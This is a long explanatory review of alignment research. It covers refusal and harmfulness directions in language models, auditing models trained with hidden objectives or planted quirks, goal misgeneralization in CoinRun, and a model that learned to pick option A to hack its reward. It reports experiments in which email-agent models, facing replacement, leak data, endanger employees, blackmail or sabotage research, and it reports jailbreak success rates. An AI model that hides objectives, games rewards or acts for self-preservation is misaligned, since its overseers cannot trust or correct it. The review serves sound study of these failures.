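The model's internal states at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of how the model responded, while those at the end of the full prompt grouped by whether it would refuse. Subtracting the average harmless state from the average harmful state at the end of the request gives a *harmfulness direction*. In Llama 2, this direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

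Clustering shows only that a researcher can read the two properties separately. Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so refusals couldn't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a *reply inversion task*, in which directions with different effects would produce different answers. They described a request to the model and asked it to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. A harmful request therefore calls for an agreeable word and a harmless one for a word of refusal, which reverses the usual link between harm and refusal.

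When asked whether a request to make a cake is harmful, the model answers "No". Zhao and colleagues found that adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With a harmful request, the refusal direction pushed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", so the model used a word of refusal but denied the harm. Quine asked for this kind of further evidence, where two accounts that agree about refusals make different predictions about another response.

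After the researchers posted *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing, because a real refusal would be declining to answer. The researchers replied that they named the "refusal direction" for its effect, which is to bring out words of refusal suited to the context, and that this may be shallower than a decision to decline. The objection leaves open whether these models have any general concept of declining, but it doesn't affect the evidence for a separate harmfulness direction.

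These results fit neither simple rule. Adding the harmfulness direction causes refusals, so the model's representation of harm partly influences its behavior. But the model also refuses requests that it represents as harmless and accepts some that it represents as harmful, so something else contributes to the decision. The post also reports that the harmfulness direction varies more between risk categories than the refusal direction does, so a model may have several representations of harm connected to a shared refusal mechanism.

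A model can also represent a request as harmful without having a rule against accepting it. Zhao and colleagues examined models that had been retrained to accept harmful requests and found the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. A probe for harmfulness would have given these models a good result even though the safety rule no longer governed their behavior. The signal may still be useful for monitoring. On one class of disguised harmful prompts, a detector based on the signal in Qwen2 caught 75%, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect harmful content, caught 17.8%.

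### Training the two signals to agree

If a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, a developer might try to link the two. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, published a training method in July that does this. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosine similarities between the model's hidden states and the harmfulness and refusal directions. For a harmful request, the method adds a penalty of

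max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where m is a target level. The penalty disappears only when both signals reach the target. For a harmless request, the method penalizes either signal for being above zero. It applies similar penalties to the first 32 tokens of the answer, because Chua and colleagues found that a harmfulness signal can appear while a model writes a harmful answer even if it was missing when the model read the request. Other terms train explicit refusals and keep answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

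The experiments compared HARC with the original models and with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The first row for each model in the table gives the average success rate across four types of prompts designed to get around refusals.

| Model | Measure | Original | Refusal training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adversarial prompts that succeeded | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
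| | Harmless requests refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |
| | Average score on general tasks | 66.8% | 64.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Adversarial prompts that succeeded | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |
| | Harmless requests refused | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |
| | Average score on general tasks | 71.4% | 63.0% | 71.7% |

Ordinary refusal training made both models refuse many more harmless requests, as expected if they had learned to refuse anything similar to the training examples. HARC reduced both kinds of mistake, which suggests the models learned something closer to a rule about harm. On a second test of harmless requests, refusals after HARC training rose slightly for Llama, from 7.4% to 8.1%, and fell for Qwen. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from linking the signals, because HARC also included the term that preserved answers to harmless requests, and ordinary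 refusal training did not.

The method depends on what the model already represents as harmful. One type of adversarial prompt produced little of either signal, and the method reduced its success rate on Llama only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues also report that further training of the weights can undo the link. They didn't test prompts designed with knowledge of the method.

It is less clear that HARC changed the rule from "refuse requests of this kind" to "avoid harm". The penalty makes the two signals appear together, which they could do without one causing the other. Because training pushed the two directions to agree, their agreement afterwards is poor evidence about the rule. The researchers also computed the initial directions from harmful requests in one dataset and harmless requests in another, so the harmfulness direction may partly reflect differences in style. The reply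 inversion task would be a better check, and so would a test using harmful and harmless requests written in the same style.

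## Whether looking inside a model recovers its rule better than testing it

The HARC experiments left it unclear whether the models had learned a rule about harm, partly because nobody knew the right answer. Some researchers avoid this problem by planting a rule in a language model and measuring how often different methods find it. They call the altered model a *model organism*, by analogy with laboratory animals. A *black-box* method uses only the model's outputs, while a *white-box* method also uses its weights or internal activity.

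### Planting an objective and checking that it took

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to do whatever it believed reward models favor. The researchers invented 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate even where it doesn't belong. They trained the model on documents that presented these biases as research findings, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and held back the other five.

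This training could have taught the model either 47 separate habits or the general objective of pleasing reward models. The held-out biases distinguish the two, because the documents mentioned them but no later training rewarded the model for acting on them. The model exploited them much more often after the training on the other 47.

A second test used biases that were new to the model. The researchers put several news articles in the prompt and asked a question about one of them. A different article reported a newly discovered bias, such as a preference for code blocks. The model adopted the new bias more often when the article attributed it to reward models than when it attributed it to, say, mathematicians or academic reviewers. Before the model was trained to exploit biases, this difference was near zero. Models not trained on the invented documents showed much less of this behavior,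 so the information in the documents mattered.

All this evidence for the planted objective is behavioral. Marks and colleagues define an objective as consistent behavior across many settings, including some outside training, and they don't require the model to represent it internally. White-box methods were therefore used to look for something that behavioral tests had already established. But the researchers could design those tests only because they knew which biases they had held back.

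Planting an objective can also fail. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. A model trained on pairs of better and worse answers exploited the held-out biases, but a model trained only to imitate the better answers did not. A researcher who checked only the trained biases could have wrongly concluded that the second model had the objective.

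### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks and colleagues then gave their model to four teams who knew nothing about the objective. The teams had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with lines about the poem itself, and list other behaviors with the same cause. The habit came from a held-out bias, so the examples used to teach the other biases didn't demonstrate it. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to what the model had learned about reward models and identify more than 90% of the biases.

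| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | An internal feature related to reward-model biases | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Odd behaviors and prefilled replies, then a similar feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled replies, then keyword searches of the data | 10 |
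| 4 | Conversation with the model only | None | More than 70 |

Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and inspected the features that became active. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the training texts that activate it most, and for one feature these included the invented documents. Such documents made up about one in 10,000 texts in the main training corpus.

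Team 3 could have used the weights but never did. It wrote the opening words of the model's reply, a technique called *prefilling*, and read hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. Before searching the data for those terms, the team searched it for a made-up person's name it had noticed there, and happened to find one of the documents.

Team 1's speed is partly a result of how the organizers formed the teams, so it is weaker evidence for white-box methods than it looks. The organizers had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders and split it after one member found the documents in 90 minutes. Team 1's time is therefore that of the fastest person in a larger group.

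Marks and colleagues also found that a much simpler method would have worked. They used Team 1's sentence as a query in a *semantic search*, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning, and one of the invented documents came 20th. The search used a small separate model and didn't need access to the model being audited, so Team 1's success doesn't show that the feature revealed anything the model had learned.

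Access to training data separates the successful teams from the unsuccessful one better than access to the model's internals does. The unsuccessful team, Team 4, had neither and found less than 15% of the behaviors. It couldn't rule out that someone had trained each odd habit into the model directly, which the data would often have shown to be false.

Sparse autoencoders worked in some cases where semantic search failed. When the model put chocolate in a recipe, for example, the relevant feature was active, while a search for similar recipes usually found nothing useful. But the researchers ran these comparisons after the game, when they knew what to look for. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the invented documents. In the original Llama, however, the same feature responded mainly to technical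 text. They didn't run a blind game, so they don't know whether an auditor would have recognized the feature's importance.

### An automated investigator

One model and four teams are too few to rank methods. In *AuditBench* (February 2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and repeated the audit thousands of times on 56 models. They trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 behaviors, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of presenting hard-coded answers as finished programs. Two versions learned the behavior from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from documents that described it. Within each pair, one model was better at keeping the behavior secret.

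The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. With the three best tools, all black-box, it succeeded in 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. These tools had the model continue a plain text, write the user's next message, or finish a reply that someone else had begun, using many varied inputs written by a second language model. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

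White-box tools clearly helped on only one of the four kinds of model. On the less secretive models trained on documents, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the less secretive models trained on conversations, and they lowered success on the more secretive models by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

The second language model accounts for nearly all of the black-box tools' advantage, so better packaging might also improve the white-box tools. The result therefore doesn't fully settle how useful internal information is. However, the researchers had already put two of the white-box tools through several rounds of filtering to make their output usable.

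Useful evidence also didn't always lead to a correct guess. For the models that hard-coded their answers, sparse autoencoders revealed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. Another tool pushed the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. The altered model's output often described faults it didn't have. The agent investigated them, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

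In other cases a white-box tool clearly helped. On one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. On two of these models, having the model write the user's messages exposed the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The model tended to invent users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent something to test.

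The training method affected success rates more than most tools did. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the less secretive models trained on documents and 22.2% on the more secretive ones trained on conversations. On the latter, the hardest group, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The tool that has a model continue a plain text worked best on models trained on documents, with success rates above 80%, probably because they learned the behavior in a similar format. A benchmark with only such models would have greatly overstated this tool's usefulness.

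### Ten answers from a hidden decision rule

A white-box tool may seem useful only because the investigator questioned the model poorly. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (April 2026) addressed this by controlling what the investigator could learn from the model's behavior. They trained 720 small models, each with a random decision rule that used one to four of ten labeled fields. For example, a model might recommend a car if it is used and costs less than a certain amount. When asked, some models explained their rule truthfully, some had learned no explanation, and some misleadingly named the wrong fields.

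Every investigator saw the same ten randomly chosen inputs with the studied model's yes-or-no answers, and most also saw the output of one tool. A language model wrote a rule that seemed to fit, and a second language model applied it to 90 new inputs. The main measure was the percentage of the studied model's answers to those inputs that the rule predicted correctly.

| Information added to the ten answers | Models with no explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
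|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it was the best method. Otherwise, only the two gradient-based tools reliably improved on the ten answers alone, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. A *gradient* measures how strongly the model's preference for yes over no would respond to a small change in the representation of each field. *Relevance patching* refines this idea. The other white-box tools, including circuit tracing, which maps influences between internal features, did about as well as the ten answers alone or slightly worse.

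Gradients were more useful for finding the right fields than for finding the whole rule. One score combined how many of the true fields an investigator named with how many of its named fields were right. Relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4% for models with no explanation. But recovering the whole rule also requires finding the thresholds and how the fields combine. For rules with four fields, every method predicted only about 57% to 61% of answers, little better than guessing.

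To find out why most white-box tools failed, Zhong and colleagues checked what the tools' scores depended on. Whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores beyond what the field's identity and value explained. For sparse autoencoders and a tool that translates internal activity into words, the figure was at most 2.3%. These tools mostly detected what the input was about, so they could read the fields without showing which ones the model used. Probes differ from causal interventions in the same way.

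The study also gives a limit on how much any tool can add. Let D be the ten answers, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible investigator, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I is the information about Y that W adds once the investigator has D, V and X. If a truthful explanation already gives the whole rule, I is zero and no white-box tool can help. A gain of 5 points requires I to be at least 0.005, which is very little compared with the 0.69 in a fair coin flip. The zero on the left means extra information never hurts an ideal investigator. The agent in *AuditBench* was not ideal, and some tools made it perform worse.

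These results support white-box methods over testing only for cases where the model won't explain itself and the investigators can't choose their inputs. Investigators who could choose them might change one field at a time and see whether the answer changed, which would give much of the information in a gradient. Zhong and colleagues list this kind of questioning as a next step.

A program with no white-box access also came close to relevance patching. It searched for decision trees that fit the ten answers and combined their votes, correctly predicting 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% of answers in the three conditions. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped nearly as much as looking inside the model, though investigators seldom know the form of a real model's rule.

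### When a complex rule is really a simple one

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) examined 80 of the *Pando* models. With almost every tool, investigators seemed to recover a model's rule more easily when the model had kept more of its original knowledge and conversational skill.

The link was just as strong for the investigator that saw only ten answers and never interacted with the model. Those answers followed the planted rule, so the model's general ability couldn't have affected the result, and something else had to explain both.

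The complexity of the rule explained this. Zhong and colleagues had assigned the final yes or no answers at random, so some splits in a decision tree led to the same answer either way. Ten of the 20 rules with two fields were equivalent to a rule with one. One tree with three fields reduced to "yes if the car is used," and every investigator recovered it perfectly. Another depended on all three of its fields (brand, number of seats and price), and investigators predicted only 63% of its answers on average.

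Wang and colleagues measured each planted rule's complexity by how well the best single-field rule could imitate it. This measure correlated with investigators' success at 0.46 to 0.78, depending on the tool. When they controlled for it, the link between success and general ability disappeared. Simple rules are easier to find and also do less damage to a model's other abilities during training.

This confounds comparisons between models with different rules. If one training method is given simpler rules, a white-box tool will seem to work better on that method's models. Comparing two tools on the same models avoids this bias, but simple rules still leave little room for a tool to help. When rules used only one field, the ten answers alone were enough to predict 94.4% of the rest. Wang and colleagues therefore retrained models on the same 80 rules with a different method and looked only at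 the changes. The tool that translates internal activity into words improved most on the models whose general ability had also improved most. Rule complexity can't explain this result, since the rules stayed the same.

Chance also affects such comparisons. Five runs of relevance patching on one model with a three-field rule recovered rules that predicted from 47% to 87% of the model's answers.

Researchers who plant a rule in a model know which function the model computes, at least on the inputs they checked, but not which algorithm it uses. The three-field tree, for example, computes the same function as "yes if the car is used", and a model that saw only inputs and answers had no reason to learn the longer version. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that their models contain decision trees.

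### How far planted rules resemble learned ones

When researchers plant a rule in a model, they can count how often a method misses it. They cannot do this for an ordinary model, because an audit that finds nothing might mean that the model has no hidden rule or that the method failed. *AuditBench* and *Pando* therefore give good evidence that several white-box tools often fail, even on models built for study, but weaker evidence about how often they would succeed on a rule that nobody planted.

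Planting a rule in a model can make it unusually easy to find. Marks and colleagues stated their model's objective in its training documents, and each successful team found those documents. An objective that emerges from ordinary training may never appear in writing. Training on a narrow set of examples can also leave obvious traces in a model's internal activity.

In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They gave models with about a billion parameters harmless quirks, such as bringing up Italian dishes in conversations about food. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that models made with different methods showed it about equally often. They then examined the models with *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal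 activity.

The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating a directly trained model. When the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise, the rate was about 11%. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. So models that show the same quirk equally often can differ greatly in how easily the oracles identify it, and a white-box search that finds no quirk is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

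The tools also worked best when Szablewski and colleagues could compare a model with its original version, which outside auditors may not have. Auditors who do have it may not need internal activity. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on ordinary web text and listed the words that the trained version scored higher as the next word than the original did. This method needs the scores behind the model's outputs but nothing from inside the network. It identified the subject of the training better than a method based on internal activity did. On models with planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

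*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviors carries over to natural ones. Wang and colleagues planted behaviors closer to natural ones, using biases that a medical model might pick up from its data. Some models chose lower doses for Asian patients, some favored a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, and some chose more aggressive treatment for young patients. The researchers trained the models only on the final answers, so any reasoning the models wrote out came from their earlier training.

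When a model gave a biased answer, its written reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time in the first group, but used age only 9% of the time in the third. An AI investigator had the most success with race and the least with age. White-box tools helped it find the race bias, which was already the easiest to find by reading the model's reasoning, but tended to hinder its search for the age bias, which the reasoning rarely revealed. In one audit for the age bias, a model with altered internal activity mentioned lithium, a drug that wasn't in the case notes. The investigator spent an entire run on a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested the patient's age.

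## Distribution shifts that separate rules with the same training behavior

The last investigator would have found the bias by changing only the patient's age. Some experiments include such a change from the start. A researcher chooses two rules, trains a system on data where both require the same behavior, and then tests it on cases where they require different behavior. The bracket-string experiment had this design, and the slippery floor separated two rewards in a similar way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

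### A coin that moved

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the obstacles varied. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else.

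The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, which happens when a system in an unfamiliar situation keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the intended one. They consider it potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence because a capable system can do more harm when pursuing a wrong goal.

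"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" distinguishes pursuing the wrong goal from failing to act competently by comparing two explanations of a recorded run, that an agent with some goal produced it and that a policy without a goal did. The run's probability under each explanation is averaged over many possible goals or many possible policies. A system misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and the run is more probable under the goal explanation. In a small grid, the calculation strongly favored a goal for a policy that went to the goal's old position. For a policy that had memorized one path and then got lost, the probability of a goal was only about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun the researchers relied on watching the agent.

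An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, so a score on the moved coins means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, only slightly more than the baseline agent's 55.5%. *CoinRun* suggests that the standard agent may simply have been better at staying alive.

More varied training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then collected coins wherever they were placed.

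### What moving the coin rules out

The first test shows that the agent's rule wasn't "go to the coin", but it doesn't show what the rule was. The agent might have learned to move right, or to go to the wall that had always stood behind the coin. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these two rules by letting the agent pass through the end wall. The agent passed through all 114 times it reached the wall.

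| Situation | "Go to the coin" | "Move right" | "Go to the wall" | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training levels | Ends at the coin | Ends at the coin | Ends at the coin | Ended at the coin |
| Coin moved | Goes to the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Usually went to the end |
| Passable end wall | Goes to the coin | Goes through the wall | Stays at the wall | Went through the wall |

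"Move right" is the only rule in the table that fits every row, but "move away from the start" fits them equally well because every level starts at the left. Another test, such as starting the agent at the right-hand end, would separate the two. A shift test can eliminate rules that don't predict the observed behavior, but it can't distinguish between the rules that do, including rules nobody has thought of.

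A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. If an agent could see and reach the coin but runs past it, it hasn't learned the intended rule. An agent that collects the moved coin might have learned to collect coins, or to collect anything round and yellow. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Its behavior in training fit "go to lines" and "go to yellow things" equally well. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

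The agent may not have a single rule. The training method produces an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to states at the end wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. Its estimates fit the rule "go to the wall", while the actor's choices fit "move right". An evaluator who inferred the agent's rule from the critic's values would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

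### Searching for levels where the goals conflict

Adding the right levels to the training data helps, but a developer may not know which ones to add. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proposed searching for levels where the policy has high regret. A policy with the wrong goal loses the most reward in levels where that goal conflicts with the intended one, so an adversary that searches for high regret should find those levels even if nobody has identified the wrong goal.

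Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal in that level. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary training aims to maximize average return, but in practice it stops at a policy within some ε of the best. They proved that if α is no larger than ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly after deployment and falls more than βC short of the best average return on the intended goal.

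Suppose a mouse has to find cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99 of 100 training mazes. A policy that always goes to that corner loses at most 1 unit of return in the remaining maze, or 0.01 per maze on average. If training can end with any policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best, it may end with this one. If the cheese is somewhere else in every maze after deployment, the policy can lose almost all of the available return.

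*Minimax regret* replaces the average with the worst case. Training looks for the policy π that achieves

min over π of max over Λ of G(π, Λ),

where Λ is any mixture of levels and G is the expected regret on that mixture. The theory assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has no regret whatever the adversary chooses. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mixture, including the one it meets after deployment. The mouse that always goes to the corner would fail, because the adversary would pick only mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

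The researchers tested this in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish that could also appear alone. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that valued keys for themselves would waste time collecting more than it could use. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

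Ordinary training needed about 10% of the levels to be distinguishing in the first and third mazes, and 1% in the second. Of the two regret-based methods compared with it, one stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again, and the other also makes small edits to the stored levels. In the first maze, both worked when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some versions worked with fewer.

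These methods need the best possible return in each level to calculate regret. When a graph algorithm supplied the exact value, the editing method avoided goal misgeneralization in all three mazes at every positive share tested. In practice, a method has to estimate this value, for example from the best return so far in that level. With that estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests. High returns were hard to achieve by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimated regret could be too low.

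An adversary also can't select a kind of level that it never encounters. When the training data contained no levels that distinguished the two goals, the method worked only if its edits could create them. The theory assumes that the reward is correct in those levels. This is a large assumption for a learned safety rule, because a reward learned from data in which two goals always agree may be wrong where they conflict. The adversary would then train the system toward the wrong goal.

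### Option A

Language models can learn the same kind of shortcut from a reward that is always correct. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school math problems into multiple-choice questions and always made option A the correct answer. A model could get full reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They tested the trained models on 135 new problems with the options in random order.

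Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and answered 31% of the questions correctly. The same model trained on shuffled options answered 82% correctly. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, so different models learned different rules from the same data.

Some models could still do the math. Accuracy alone would have suggested that Qwen2.5 3B had lost this ability, but a second language model judged that in 66% of its answers it had reached the correct solution in its reasoning and then selected a wrong option. A simpler check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, gave 19%. The two estimates differ a lot, but both were between nearly zero and 6% after training on shuffled options.

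The researchers also gave the models a choice between a harmful act and honest work. Qwen2.5 1.5B chose the harmful act in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. An evaluator who tested only the first order might have concluded that training on math problems had made the model malicious. This was only one prompt, but swapping the options is an easy way to check whether a model is choosing by position or by content.

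Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for another 200 steps with the options shuffled. Some recovered on math, but two of the Qwen2.5 1.5B models still used the shortcut elsewhere, choosing A for about 84% of 50 general-knowledge questions. Correcting a rule in the situation where its fault was first noticed may therefore leave the fault in place in other situations.

### Cheese preferences and two sets of values

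If the training examples fit several rules, a developer can try to influence which one the model learns by explaining the examples beforehand. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this with stated cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is cheap, because it is American, or for no further reason.

The researchers wrote two *model specs*, documents that describe a model's intended character. One attributed the cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other to a liking for American things. They generated many documents discussing each spec and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

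The copy trained on documents about affordability generalized to preferring cheaper items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, while the other generalized to more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents without the cheese conversations showed weaker versions of these values, so both the documents and the conversations contributed.

This is unusually clear evidence that behavior in training doesn't determine the rule a model learns, because the two copies saw identical examples. But it doesn't show that either model learned the value exactly as written. A model that generally likes cheap things would answer many of these questions the same way as one that cares about other people and wants everyone to be able to afford those things.

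Li and colleagues also tested the method on safety-relevant behavior. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They trained the models on documents about the spec and then on simple conversations that followed it. In the tests, each model acted as a company's email agent, came across information that it might be replaced, and could try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee.

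| Model | Misconduct before | Conversations with written reasoning, no documents | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column is the baseline, which is based on the first stage of deliberative alignment, an existing method. With much more data, the baseline caught up on Qwen3, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero. Training on the documents first therefore produced the intended behavior more efficiently, but at least on this test, the baseline could produce it too.

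The spec also made a difference. Li and colleagues wrote three versions with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third divided them into detailed subrules and was as long as the version with reasons. Adding either reasons or subrules reduced misconduct, including cases where a model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful act. On Qwen2.5, these cases fell from 20% with only the rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. On Qwen3, they fell from 6% to 2% with subrules and 0% with reasons. A model could therefore learn the words of a rule and still apply it in a way its authors would reject.

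Training a model on examples of good behavior doesn't always improve its behavior in other settings. In OpenAI's March 2026 study *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action in fictional scenarios. They trained another copy on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one. All the models were then trained to reason about math and code. The copy trained on right choices did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but on tests with agents, neither copy differed significantly from a model trained on no such documents.

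The two studies are compatible. OpenAI's documents described scenarios, while Li and colleagues' documents explained a spec. OpenAI also did no safety training afterwards, to isolate the effect of the documents. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the documents alone were far less effective than the documents and conversations together.

### Reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues showed that training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of resisting temptation prevented far more misconduct when the responses also discussed ethics. To get such responses, they added instructions to the prompt, such as to act openly and within established rules, then removed those instructions before training. The discussion of ethics was in the visible answer, not in hidden reasoning.

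These examples closely resembled the tests, so the researchers also built a dataset that was less similar. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, whereas in the tests the model itself faces the dilemma and has tools it could misuse. Training on three million tokens of advice lowered the misconduct rate to about 1%, the same reduction as training on roughly 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misconduct.

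The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, only slightly below the original 22%, even though the answers were still advice about ethical dilemmas. Better answers generalized better, but this comparison doesn't isolate what made them better, so we can't conclude from it that the model learned a principle because it saw reasons.

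Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like those in the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on those scenarios. Someone who used only the blackmail test could have concluded that the two models had learned equally good rules.

Another test changed only the AI's name in the scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when that name was not Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about fictional AIs. If so, its safety rule was partly about how Claude behaves, and the model followed the rule less reliably when playing another character.

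### When the examples fit both

The experiments so far changed a model's weights, but *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) puts examples in the prompt instead. Each prompt describes 5, 20 or 40 choices that a user made between two AI tools. The preferred tool always has the same value and the same surface feature. For example, the user might always choose a tool that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The final question swaps the surface features, so the model has to predict whether the user would choose an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

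The score is the share of questions on which the model follows the value. Across nine models it averaged 0.30, and every model scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Larger models scored slightly lower than smaller ones from the same family. The rate was 0.51 when the preferred value was tradition and 0.42 when it was universalism.

Whether following the surface feature is an error depends on what the user wanted, and the examples don't settle that. By Bayes' rule,

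P(value | examples) / P(feature | examples) = [P(examples | value) / P(examples | feature)] × [P(value) / P(feature)].

If both explanations predict every choice equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1. The model's prediction then depends only on the probability it gave each explanation beforehand, and more examples can't help. The results fit this, since the score was about 0.30 whether the model was given 5, 20 or 40 choices. A user who has picked the formal tool 40 times may just like formal tools. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable.

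The validation studies don't show whether people would infer the values from the same examples. People predicted the value-based choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred, and the options hadn't yet been re-paired. The result shows only that people could recognize the values in the descriptions.

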